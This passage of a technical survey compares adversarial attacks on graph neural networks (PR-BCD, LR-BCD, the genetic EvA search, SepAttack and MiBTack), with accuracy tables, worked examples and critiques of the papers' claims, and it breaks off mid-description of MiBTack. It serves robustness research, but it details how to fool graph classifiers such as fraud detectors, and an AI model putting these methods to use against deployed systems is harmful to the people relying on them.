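The block attacks were slightly stronger than the dense attacks they replace. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed the GCN's accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. With more changes, the GCN did worse than such a network.

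Geisler and colleagues see a trend for large graphs to be more fragile, but the budgets are not comparable across graphs. Products has about nine times as many edges per node as Cora ML, so a budget set at the same percentage of edges allows about nine times as many flips per node. On ogbn-arxiv, only 29% of the nodes were targets, but the budget was based on all edges. Geisler and colleagues estimate that this made the budget per target about four times as large as on the small graphs. They leave a rigorous study of graph size to future work.

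GR-BCD, the greedy version, looks as good as PR-BCD on an ordinary GCN, but not on a defended model. Soft Median, the paper's own defence, replaces the sum over neighbours with an average that gives little weight to neighbours far from the median. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD flips computed on a GCN left a Soft Median model with 75.2% accuracy. Adaptive attacks, which are computed on the defended model itself, reduced its accuracy to 69.0% with PR-BCD but only to 74.9% with GR-BCD.

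For local attacks, the budget was a share of the target's degree, and every target had enough neighbours to allow at least one flip. The table gives the percentage of targets whose predicted class changed, for budgets of 25%, 50% and 100% of the degree. The victim is a fixed GCN.

| Graph | PR-BCD | Nettack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 38, 64, 96 | 37, 53, 92 | 36, 51, 82 |
| CiteSeer | 42, 66, 85 | 43, 67, 86 | 34, 50, 72 |
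| ogbn-arxiv | 92, 100, 100 | – | 58, 90, 98 |

PR-BCD had an advantage here because it used the victim's own gradients, whereas Nettack and SGA used linear surrogates. It clearly beat Nettack on Cora ML at the two larger budgets. On CiteSeer, Nettack was ahead at every budget, but by only one target out of 120. PR-BCD also beat SGA in evasion when the victim was the same kind of linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate. Geisler and colleagues suspect that SGA does worse because it confines its changes to a subgraph.

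On the largest graphs, a budget of only 10% of the target node's degree changed the prediction for 88% of targets on Products with a GCN and for 90% on Papers100M with PPRGo. The Papers100M figure comes from a single run with 40 targets.

PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find the best possible attack, so all these accuracies are upper bounds on the models' accuracy under that attack. PR-BCD also requires a victim model with usable gradients.

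### LR-BCD: a limit for every node

A global budget does not limit how many flips may hit the same node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues calculate that a budget of 5% allows 798 changes on Cora-ML, where most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. When they ran PR-BCD with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the misclassified nodes had received more changed edges than they originally had neighbours. Some of the same researchers had earlier found, using artificial graphs whose true classes are known, that changes of this size usually alter the true class. Some of PR-BCD's successes may therefore not be errors by the model.

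Locally constrained Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (LR-BCD) adds a separate budget for each node. In most experiments, this is half the node's degree, rounded down. Each flip counts against the budgets of both endpoints, so a node with a single neighbour, whose budget is zero, can neither lose its edge nor gain a new one. Gradient attacks often select such poorly connected nodes as new neighbours, which this budget prevents.

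LR-BCD differs from PR-BCD only in the projection. Finding the closest list of values that satisfies thousands of overlapping limits is hard, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It goes through the candidate flips from highest value to lowest and accepts each one that still fits within the global budget and the budgets of both nodes. If a node has a budget of 1 and candidates with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, accepting the first leaves 0.1, which is too little for either of the others. Sorting the block takes little time, so LR-BCD scales as well as PR-BCD.

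Gosch and colleagues compared the two attacks in the inductive setting. They targeted 10% of the nodes and set the global budget as a share of the edges at those nodes. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in percent. The Squirrel dataset is the version without duplicates.

| Graph | No attack | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
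| CiteSeer | 72.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 15.8 |

The local limits weaken the attack, and on the citation networks they weaken it more at the larger budget. On Cora-ML, they reduce the attack's effect by about 2 percentage points at a 10% budget and about 10 points at 25%, where LR-BCD still has about three-quarters of PR-BCD's effect. LR-BCD without the local limits performed about as well as PR-BCD, so the greedy projection does not explain the loss.

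LR-BCD, however, was stronger than PR-BCD against a GAT. With a budget of 25%, LR-BCD reduced the GAT's accuracy to about 27% on Cora-ML and about 29% on CiteSeer, while PR-BCD reduced it only to about 33% and about 36%. PR-BCD can choose any set of flips that LR-BCD can, so it must have missed considerably better attacks on this architecture.

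## EvA: genetic search without gradients

EvA (Evolutionary Attack) tests complete sets of edge flips on the victim model and recombines the ones that work best, whereas gradient attacks estimate how much damage each flip would do. Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, mainly as a global evasion attack. The attacker needs only the model's predicted labels for each changed graph and the true labels of the attacked nodes, not the model's parameters or gradients. EvA is therefore a black-box attack under Dai and colleagues' categories, but not under Ngo and colleagues' definition, in which a black-box attacker has no labels.

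The idea dates from 2018, when Dai and colleagues included a genetic algorithm among their attacks. It kept a population of changed graphs and scored each one by the victim model's loss. It created new candidates by replacing, with some probability, one end of a changed edge with another node. Gradient attacks soon did better, and researchers largely dropped the approach. Akhondzadeh and colleagues blame its weaker results on the choice of loss and the way the algorithm mutated its candidates.

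### How the search works

EvA numbers all pairs of nodes and represents a candidate as a list of Δ of these numbers, one for each flip in the budget. Such a list can't exceed the budget. If a number occurs twice, it counts as a single flip. The first candidates are random, and each generation then goes through these steps:

1. Apply each candidate's flips to the clean graph, run the victim model, and record its accuracy on the attacked nodes. A lower accuracy means a fitter candidate.
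2. Carry the best candidates over to the next generation.
3. Choose parents in small tournaments. In each one, draw two candidates at random and take the fitter one.
4. Cut the lists of two parents at the same random places and splice the pieces into a new list (crossover).
5. Replace a few numbers in the new lists with random ones (mutation).

Most experiments used 1,024 candidates, 500 generations, 30 cuts per crossover and a 1% chance of replacing each number. A higher mutation rate weakened the attack.

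EvA considers only node pairs that include at least one attacked node. In the main Cora-ML experiment, which attacked 281 nodes, this leaves 749,989 of the 3,946,645 possible pairs. Each new pair that mutation introduces must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, but the other node can be any node, including one that the model already misclassifies.

This example follows one generation on a graph with six nodes, using invented model responses. The attacker may make three flips and targets nodes 1 to 4, all of which the model classifies correctly at first. The node pairs are numbered from 1 (nodes 1 and 2) to 15 (nodes 5 and 6).

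| Candidate | List | Pairs flipped | Misclassified nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent P | 3, 8, 12 | 1–4, 2–5, 3–6 | 2 | 75% |
| Parent Q | 5, 7, 11 | 1–6, 2–4, 3–5 | 1 | 75% |
| Child after crossover | 5, 8, 12 | 1–6, 2–5, 3–6 | 1, 2 | 50% |
| Child after mutation | 5, 8, 14 | 1–6, 2–5, 4–6 | 1, 2, 4 | 25% |

Crossover takes the first number from Q and the other two from P, combining the flip that caused the model to misclassify node 1 with the one that caused it to misclassify node 2. Mutation then replaces the number 12, whose flip had caused no misclassification. The new pair must include node 3 or node 4 because the model already misclassifies the other two targets.

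### Flips that help alone and hurt together

A gradient can give a wrong estimate of a single flip's effect, and it can also fail to capture how several flips interact. Two flips that each raise the loss on their own may lower it together, or the reverse. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled random pairs of flips at the same node on Cora-ML and found several such cases for each node, with both the tanh margin and cross-entropy losses.

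For example, suppose a small network averages the values of the target and its neighbours, and the rival class's score rises as this average moves away from zero in either direction. Two ReLU units can compute this score. The target has a value of 0.6 and no neighbours.

| Neighbours added | Average | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One with value 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One with value −2 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
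| Both of these | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| One with value −1.5 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Two with value −1.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two neighbours each help the attacker, but together they nearly cancel out. A greedy attack that recomputed its scores after the first flip would avoid choosing both. It would be more likely to miss the pair with value −1.5, because each neighbour alone lowers the rival's score, but the two together raise it. EvA scores complete lists of flips, so it can keep such a pair once both flips occur in the same list.

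EvA also avoids the errors of the relaxation that PGD and PR-BCD rely on, because every candidate is already a set of whole flips.

### Which changes made the difference

Akhondzadeh and colleagues reimplemented the 2018 genetic algorithm as a global attack and added their improvements separately to find out which ones mattered. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) on Cora-ML after the attack. Its accuracy before the attack was 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges that touch attacked nodes.

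| Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm | 80.7 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| With the new mutation | 78.5 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| With accuracy as fitness | 75.1 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| EvA (both changes) | 74.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 |
| PR-BCD | 76.4 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy with accuracy, which alone is enough to beat PR-BCD. As in gradient attacks, cross-entropy wastes budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. The new mutation matters more at larger budgets, probably because more nodes are already misclassified by then. Restricting mutation to pairs that touch any attacked node also helps, but less than excluding misclassified nodes.

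Using accuracy as the fitness measure worked only slightly better than using a margin-based loss. Since PR-BCD already uses the tanh margin, the choice of loss can't explain all of EvA's lead. The paper's explanation is that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima (solutions that no small change improves), while EvA's varied population can get past them.

Experiments with more computation partly support this explanation. On PubMed, EvA kept improving with a larger population and, to a lesser extent, with more generations. PR-BCD hardly improved with more rounds or with blocks of up to 4 million pairs. But splitting the attack into many smaller ones did improve PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv, so it can benefit from extra computation used differently.

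### Results by graph, model and budget

The main experiments trained each model without the test nodes, which made up 10% of the graph, and then attacked those nodes. The attacked models included GCN, GAT, APPNP and GPRGNN. The last two first pass each node's features through a small neural network and then combine the results over many hops, using fixed weights in APPNP and learned weights in GPRGNN. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent under PR-BCD and then under EvA, averaged over five data splits.

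| Graph | Model | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 76.4, 74.8 | 66.5, 53.0 | 58.5, 42.0 | 47.2, 35.4 |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 70.1, 64.2 | 58.6, 41.0 | 49.6, 15.3 | 36.9, 8.1 |
| Cora-ML | APPNP | 78.7, 76.7 | 68.8, 56.5 | 61.6, 49.3 | 50.0, 41.4 |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 75.0, 72.5 | 64.8, 51.5 | 57.9, 42.2 | 48.7, 34.5 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 87.4, 86.7 | 81.0, 72.7 | 74.3, 58.3 | 67.6, 44.3 |
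| CiteSeer | GAT | 84.5, 81.5 | 76.6, 67.1 | 70.0, 51.2 | 63.2, 27.6 |
| CiteSeer | APPNP | 87.3, 86.9 | 81.8, 74.3 | 76.6, 65.0 | 69.3, 54.8 |
| CiteSeer | GPRGNN | 88.5, 87.3 | 82.0, 73.5 | 77.1, 61.4 | 69.6, 50.1 |
| PubMed | GCN | 75.0, 72.6 | 64.2, 56.2 | 55.5, 42.9 | 43.9, 39.1 |
| PubMed | GAT | 71.3, 69.2 | 59.7, 52.2 | 49.9, 33.6 | 35.9, 24.2 |
| PubMed | APPNP | 75.5, 73.9 | 65.1, 57.1 | 57.2, 47.0 | 45.8, 41.9 |
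| PubMed | GPRGNN | 74.4, 72.0 | 64.5, 56.0 | 56.2, 51.5 | 45.8, 42.4 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA beats the best earlier attack by about 11 points on average. The lead is much smaller at low budgets. Across these three graphs and four models, it averages about 2 points at a 1% budget, 10 points at 5%, and 15 points at 10% and above.

On Cora-ML, a 5% budget is roughly 80 flips if each edge counts once. EvA lowered the GCN's accuracy by 28 points, which is 79 additional errors among the 281 test nodes, or about one per flip. PR-BCD caused about one additional error for every two flips. PR-BCD does not seem to have been badly tuned for this comparison, because Gosch and colleagues had obtained almost the same accuracy with it in a similar setup, 57.4% at a 10% budget.

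The CiteSeer results are not comparable with those from other papers. The paper lists 3,312 nodes for this graph, but its percentages fit test sets of 168 nodes, which would be 10% of a graph with about 1,680 nodes. The experiments therefore probably used a smaller version of the graph, which would also help explain the unusually high accuracy.

EvA also beat PR-BCD on two networks of products that Amazon customers often buy together. With a 10% budget, it lowered accuracy to 67.0% on the photo network and 60.1% on the computer network, compared with 71.6% and 62.0% for PR-BCD.

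Defended models were also vulnerable to EvA. Under a 10% EvA attack on Cora-ML, adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy from 42.0% to 49.1% when it used PR-BCD and to 50.0% when it used EvA. Soft Median was more robust. EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to push Soft Median's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges, while about 5% was enough for many other models.

### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

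EvA's lead is much smaller in the transductive setting. Against a GCN on Cora-ML with a 10% budget, EvA lowered accuracy to 60.5%, while PR-BCD lowered it to 65.5%. With a 20% budget, PR-BCD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 56.1% compared with 57.4% for EvA.

EvA can also obey a separate limit for each node, as LR-BCD does. It accepts flips in order of how often they occur in the population, as long as neither node exceeds its limit, and replaces the rest with random ones. With a 10% budget, this version lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 56.1%, compared with 64.4% for LR-BCD. On PubMed, LR-BCD was stronger at budgets of 10% or more, by over 6 points at 20%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain that so many flips on PubMed break the limits that replacing them at random makes the search very noisy.

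Even when these limits were not enforced, EvA exceeded them less often than PR-BCD did. In an experiment with a 10% budget, both attacks mostly chose nodes with few links, but EvA used a larger share of its budget on nodes with many links and on nodes with high margins than PR-BCD did.

For a single target node, accuracy is a poor measure of fitness because it can only be 0 or 1. Every failed candidate gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the search, and it becomes random. EvA therefore uses the tanh margin for single targets. In tests on Cora-ML with up to ten flips per target, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. EvA did better than PR-BCD with budgets of two or more flips, but worse with one.

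EvA's weakness with a single flip is unsurprising, because crossover can't combine anything when each list has only one number, and at the usual mutation rate only about ten of the 1,024 candidates change in each generation. An attacker with one flip could instead test all 2,809 possible flips at the target. The experiment doesn't show whether EvA beats greedy brute force, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found to be the strongest local attack.

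### Divide and conquer on large graphs

On ogbn-arxiv, even a 1% budget allows around 6,000 flips, too many for random changes and splicing to optimize well. EvA therefore divides the attacked nodes into groups and gives each group a share of the budget proportional to its number of edges. It attacks the groups in turn, keeping the earlier flips, and measures accuracy on all attacked nodes at the end.

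Dividing the problem greatly reduces the number of possible solutions. With a million candidate pairs and four flips, there are 10²⁴ possible lists. Splitting the four flips evenly between two groups leaves only 10¹² lists per group. But the search can no longer weigh flips for one group against flips for another, so it may miss the best overall combination.

The experiments used 98 groups of 500 nodes, with 45 candidates and 300 generations for each group. At a 1% budget, each group gets about 60 flips, close to the size of a 5% attack on Cora-ML. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in percent under attack, compared with 70.5% without an attack.

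| Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm, stored as lists | 69.8 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
| EvA, undivided | 66.9 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| EvA, divided | 61.1 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 47.6 |

Without the division, EvA was slightly weaker at a 1% budget than PR-BCD, which reduced accuracy to 66.3%. Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD much stronger, though it still did not match EvA. Much of EvA's advantage on this graph therefore comes from the division, which other attacks can also use. On Cora-ML, the division did not help.

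These accuracies are higher than the 23.5% that Geisler and colleagues reported for PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv with a 10% budget, but that budget was a share of all edges in the graph, so it allowed far more flips per attacked node.

### The cost of the search

With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 1,024 × 500 = 512,000 changed graphs, while PR-BCD needs about 600 gradient computations. On ogbn-arxiv, the divided attack evaluates about 1.3 million graphs, although each population is much smaller.

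EvA saves time by placing many changed copies of the graph side by side, with no edges between them, and running the model on all of them at once, but this takes more memory. In tests on PubMed using an Nvidia H100 GPU, runs that reached similar accuracy took roughly three to four minutes and used about 5 to 30 GB of memory, depending on how many copies they evaluated together. EvA and PR-BCD performed about equally well when run for less than a minute, so EvA's advantage on PubMed depends on giving it more time.

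The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for a real attacker. Someone trying to fool a fraud detector can't easily submit half a million versions of a social network and collect the predictions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many queries can be unrealistic and leave a more efficient version to future work. For developers testing their own model, the queries take only computing time.

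EvA is also not guaranteed to find the best possible attack. Its results depend on random choices, and it finds better attacks with larger populations, so smaller populations miss some of them.

### Attacking more than accuracy

Since fitness can be any number the attacker can compute, EvA also works on targets that are hard to attack with gradients. One is the robustness certificate, a guarantee that a prediction will not change under a given number of flips. A common way to obtain it is to classify many randomly altered copies of the graph and check that a large enough majority agree. EvA reduced the number of nodes with a large enough majority, while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

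EvA also attacked conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of classes that should include the true one with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction relies on a calibration sample that resembles the test data. EvA changed edges after training, which made the sets miss the true class more often than the chosen probability allows. A separate attack made the sets larger and so less useful.

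### What this means for earlier robustness figures

EvA's results suggest that the upper bounds on accuracy obtained with PR-BCD are often far too high. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD needed a 15% budget to reduce the GCN's accuracy to about 53%, while EvA needed only 5%. PR-BCD would thus make the model appear to withstand three times as many flips. At a 1% budget the two attacks differ by only about 2 points on average, so earlier figures for very small budgets may need less correction.

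The error also varies between models, which can distort comparisons of their robustness. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the GAT was 9 points less accurate than the GCN under PR-BCD, but 27 points less accurate under EvA. An earlier sign of this problem was that LR-BCD beat PR-BCD on GATs despite having stricter limits. A new defence may likewise look strong against PR-BCD partly because the attack fails to find the right flips, so also testing it with a gradient-free search is worth the extra computation.

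## SepAttack: a formula for feature perturbations

SepAttack changes only node features, not edges. The attacks described so far search for changes step by step, whereas SepAttack computes the whole perturbation from a formula. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives this formula for a white-box attacker, who needs the model's weights but no gradients.

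### The problem on a linearized GCN

Let ΔX be the matrix of changes to the features, with one row per node and one column per feature. Without the ReLU, as in Nettack's surrogate, a GCN with L layers has the logits Â^L X W, where W is the merged weight matrix. Adding ΔX to the features therefore shifts the logits by Â^L ΔX W. In this evasion attack, the attacker solves

maximize ‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂  subject to  ‖ΔX‖_F² ≤ γ

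The constraint limits the sum of the squared entries of ΔX. If the features are binary, every flip adds or subtracts 1, so this sum is the number of flips. The relaxation also allows fractional changes. The objective is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The solution below also maximizes the sum of all squared logit changes, so "total output shift" fairly describes the goal.

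### Deriving the optimum

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms:

‖Â^L ΔX W‖₂ ≤ ‖Â^L‖₂ · ‖ΔX‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ ≤ 1 · √γ · σ₁

Here σ₁ is the top singular value of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a feature vector. The top singular direction, w₁, is the vector of length one that W stretches by this factor.

The norm of Â^L is 1 because Â never lengthens a vector and leaves the vector s with entries s_u = √d_u unchanged, where d_u is again the number of u's neighbours plus one. Entry u of Âs is the sum of √d_v / √(d_u d_v) = 1/√d_u over the nodes v consisting of u and its neighbours. These d_u equal terms add up to √d_u.

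The attacker reaches the upper limit by combining the two special vectors:

ΔX* = √γ · ( s / ‖s‖ ) · w₁ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same vector, w₁. The graph determines how much each node's features change, and the weights determine the direction of the change. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle and prove it with a longer argument that uses the eigenvectors of Â. The node part is the same for any number of layers.

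For example, nodes with 3 and 8 neighbours have d = 4 and d = 9, so the lengths of their feature changes are in the ratio 2 to 3. The budget is measured in squared lengths, so the nodes' shares of it are in the ratio 4 to 9. On Cora with γ = 100, the lengths are about 0.17 and 0.26.

Mafi and colleagues also state that the relaxed optimum is an upper limit for whole flips on an ordinary GCN. This is true of the linearized model but not in general. Consider an isolated node with one feature x, two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, and an output that adds the two units. Without the ReLU, the output is x − x = 0, so W = 0 and the limit is zero. But the ReLU makes the output |x|, so flipping the feature from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1.

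### From fractions to word flips

The attacker obtains binary flips by giving word j at node u the score √d_u · w₁ⱼ. A positive score favours adding the word, and a negative score favours removing it. The attacker discards impossible flips, such as adding a word that is already there, and makes the γ flips with the largest absolute scores among the rest.

The table continues the example with three words:

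| Word's entry in w₁ | Node with 3 neighbours | Node with 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | missing: add it, score 1.2 | present: no flip |
| −0.5 | present: remove it, score −1.0 | missing: no flip |
| +0.3 | missing: add it, score 0.6 | missing: add it, score 0.9 |

With a budget of two, both flips go to the node with 3 neighbours, although the continuous solution gives the other node the larger share. Rounding also concentrates the attack on fewer nodes. The continuous solution changes every paper in Cora slightly, but γ = 100 allows only 100 whole flips, so at least 2,608 of the 2,708 papers stay unchanged.

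If the attacker controls only some nodes, SepAttack sets the shares of all other nodes to zero and scales up the rest to use the full budget. This is a heuristic, because the exact solution of the relaxed problem uses the leading eigenvector of the submatrix of Â^{2L} for the controlled nodes, which also depends on how those nodes are connected. In tests with 100 randomly chosen nodes, the heuristic did better than equal or random shares.

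A real attacker may not control any hubs. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) limits how many nodes the attacker may change and how many neighbours each of those nodes may have. Weighting by degree matters less under these limits, because the permitted nodes differ less in degree.

### Single targets: the comparison with Nettack

For a single target, Mafi and colleagues derive a different formula. It maximizes the same loss as Nettack, so it gives each word flip the same score that Nettack does.

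They attacked 40 correctly classified test nodes per graph in each of five runs, changing one to five words per target. An influencer attack could change words only at the target's neighbours. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on a two-layer GCN for three of the five budgets.

| Graph | Attack | Time per target | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack, direct | 5 ms | 13.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
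| Cora | Nettack, direct | 352 ms | 8.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Cora | Integrated gradients, direct | 154 s | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Cora | SepAttack, influencer | 6 ms | 9.5 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Cora | Nettack, influencer | 407 ms | 6.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack, direct | 12 ms | 8.5 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| CiteSeer | Nettack, direct | 417 ms | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| CiteSeer | Integrated gradients, direct | 524 s | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
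| CiteSeer | SepAttack, influencer | 13 ms | 7.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| CiteSeer | Nettack, influencer | 489 ms | 5.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

SepAttack had the highest success rate in all 20 combinations of graph, attack mode and budget. It succeeded in 3 to 18 more of the 200 attacks than Nettack did. In direct attacks it was about 70 times as fast as Nettack on Cora and 35 times as fast on CiteSeer. But Nettack also takes less than half a second per target, so the difference matters mainly to someone attacking many nodes.

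SepAttack's higher success rate is puzzling, because both attacks score word flips in the same way. On the linearized model, the scores of separate flips add up, so both methods should find the best set as long as the strongest rival class stays the same. SepAttack may have benefited from knowing the victim's own weights, since Mafi and colleagues classify it as white-box and Nettack as gray-box. Nettack's co-occurrence test, if it was active, would also have ruled out some words. No experiment tests these explanations separately. The comparison doesn't test the theorem either, because the formula for single targets uses neither √d nor w₁.

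### Attacks on the whole graph

The theorem applies to attacks on all nodes at once. Mafi and colleagues compared SepAttack with 40 steps of PGD on the features and with a single gradient step. All three had a budget of γ = 100. SepAttack tried both ΔX* and −ΔX* and kept the more damaging one, because the ReLU responds differently to the two. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off a GCN's accuracy.

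| Graph | SepAttack | PGD | Single gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 23.0 | 16.0 |
| CiteSeer | 12.5 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Cora-ML | 57.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 |
| PubMed | 43.7 | 64.1 | 47.8 |

PGD caused more errors than SepAttack on every graph, and a single gradient step did too on two of them. The perturbation that maximizes the total shift is therefore far from the one that causes the most errors.

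One reason is that SepAttack moves the logits of every node in the same direction, so in the linearized model it can't cause errors on nodes in the class whose logit gains the most, whereas PGD can push each node towards its own strongest rival class. Another is that the objective doesn't account for how the shift is distributed across nodes. If the graph contained an isolated node, using the whole budget on that node would produce the same maximum shift, √γ · σ₁, but at most one error. The proof excludes this case by assuming a connected graph, but the objective still increases when a node moves further after the model has misclassified it.

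*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, under certain assumptions, each additional perturbed node adds fewer errors than the last. Its attack therefore avoids nodes close to those it has already selected, a correction that SepAttack's formula lacks.

SepAttack did better on three small heterophilic graphs, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell, where its average misclassification rate was 6.5 to 11.9 points higher than the best gradient attack's. On Wisconsin it reached 73.7%, compared with 65.9% for PGD. PGD could have chosen SepAttack's perturbation, so its search must have failed to find a good solution there. Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue of Â is about 2.2 to 2.3 on these graphs, but their proof shows that it is exactly 1 for any undirected graph. The experiments may have treated the links as directed, in which case the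 theorem doesn't apply.

### How much the degree weighting contributes

An ablation replaced each part of the formula with a random vector. On Cora-ML, the full attack reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%. With random node shares it reduced accuracy only to 74.3%, and with a random feature direction it had almost no effect.

The comparison with random shares makes weighting by degree look more important than it is, because some of the random shares were negative. Neighbours then moved in opposite directions, and their changes partly cancelled out. Degree weighting added only 3 to 10 points over equal shares for all nodes, which is a fairer comparison. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving all nodes in the same direction. On PubMed, an attack that made the same change to every feature of every node even did slightly better than SepAttack at the largest budget.

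Mafi and colleagues also used the formula for adversarial training, by penalizing changes in the model's output under ΔX* and −ΔX*. This raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on PubMed. They didn't test the trained models against attacks in other directions. The undefended Cora model's 16.0% accuracy is also far below the 65.4% it kept in the ablation under the same budget. The two experiments used different training splits, but the paper does not explain the large difference.

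### Transfer to other architectures

The node part of the formula depends only on the graph, so it is the same for every architecture. Mafi and colleagues therefore expected SepAttack to transfer well between models that also share the direction w₁. They computed perturbations on a GCN and applied them to GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet, which combines the outputs of all its layers. The transfer rate is the drop in the other model's accuracy divided by the drop in the GCN's.

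With continuous features, SepAttack's perturbations transferred almost completely, at 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed. This is not specific to SepAttack, since PGD and the single gradient step also came within 6 points of 100%. PGD's transferred perturbations still did more damage than SepAttack's because its attack on the GCN was stronger.

Transfer was much weaker on the graphs with binary features:

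| Graph | Attack | GAT | GraphSAGE | APPNP | JKNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SepAttack | 50% | 27% | 52% | 73% |
| Cora | PGD | 79% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| CiteSeer | SepAttack | 22% | 31% | 20% | 43% |
| CiteSeer | PGD | 66% | 77% | 64% | 88% |

The paper's main text gives SepAttack's range as 21% to 69%, slightly narrower than in these detailed results. The GCN's losses match those in the ablation, which limited only the sum of squares, so the attacks appear to have changed the binary features by fractional amounts. Transfer of whole word flips therefore remains untested.

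Mafi and colleagues say the difference arises because the architectures share w₁ on continuous features but not on binary ones. They don't compare the directions, so their only evidence is the transfer rates they are trying to explain.

### High-degree nodes and the 2026 benchmark

Mafi and colleagues conclude that degree governs how vulnerable a graph is to feature changes. But the formula gives well-connected nodes a larger share because their features affect many other nodes, not because their own predictions are easier to change. Flipping a word at a target node t affects t's own logits with weight [Â²]_tt. If all nearby nodes have the same degree d, counting the node itself, this weight is 1/d. It is 0.25 for a node with 3 neighbours and 0.11 for one with 8, so the same flip moves the better-connected node's logits less than half as far.

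Feature-attack results from Ngo and colleagues support the same conclusion. In an appendix to their benchmark, they tested feature versions of five attacks on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The attacks succeeded on 11.92% of high-degree targets and 94.85% of low-degree targets. These results contradict the idea that hubs are the easiest nodes to misclassify, but not the theorem, because each attack targeted a single node.

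The next table gives the misclassification rates in percent for a GCN in the evasion setting, with budgets of one and five changes.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.2, 64.1 | 24.0, 60.7 | 36.8, 59.2 |
| Nettack | 29.3, 63.3 | 25.1, 59.2 | 35.2, 58.9 |
| PGD | 29.6, 59.1 | 27.7, 54.9 | 35.1, 46.3 |
| PR-BCD | 31.1, 66.0 | 27.9, 63.2 | 30.1, 53.3 |
| SGA | 28.5, 61.6 | 22.7, 57.2 | 35.1, 56.0 |

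PR-BCD was strongest on Cora and CiteSeer at both budgets, but Nettack had the best average rank (1.52) across all four undefended models, both settings and all budgets, followed by FGA (2.56).

It is doubtful that these figures measure feature changes alone. With one change on Cora, Nettack's feature version reached 29.3%, almost the same as the 29.6% that Ngo and colleagues report for one edge flip. In the SepAttack experiments, changing one word with Nettack succeeded on only 8.0% of targets. The choice of targets may explain part of this gap, since the benchmark deliberately includes the nodes with the fewest neighbours. But Ngo and colleagues don't say whether the edges stayed fixed. If the attacks could also flip edges, those flips may have caused most of the errors.

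## How many edge changes one node needs

An attack with a fixed budget shows whether Δ flips are enough to fool the model, but not whether fewer would have worked. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, therefore leave the budget open. Their attack, MiBTack, looks for the smallest set of flips that makes the model misclassify a given target:

minimize Σ_u δ_u  subject to  m(δ) < 0 and δ_u ∈ {0, 1}

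Here δ_u is 1 if the attacker flips the pair formed by the target and node u, and m(δ) is the target's classification margin after the flips. MiBTack is a white-box evasion attack that changes only the target's own edges.

PGD cannot directly find the fewest edge flips that fool the classifier. It relies on projecting onto the set of allowed flips, which is easy for a fixed budget but hard for the set of flips that fool a neural network, because that set has no simple shape. Running PGD separately for every possible budget would be slow, so MiBTack changes the budget during a single run.

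### Adjusting the budget during the search

1. For each wrong class, find the single flip that moves the target furthest towards it. Start from the most damaging of these flips, with a budget of one.
2. Take a gradient step on the fractional flips, as in PGD.
3. Keep at most Δ values above zero.
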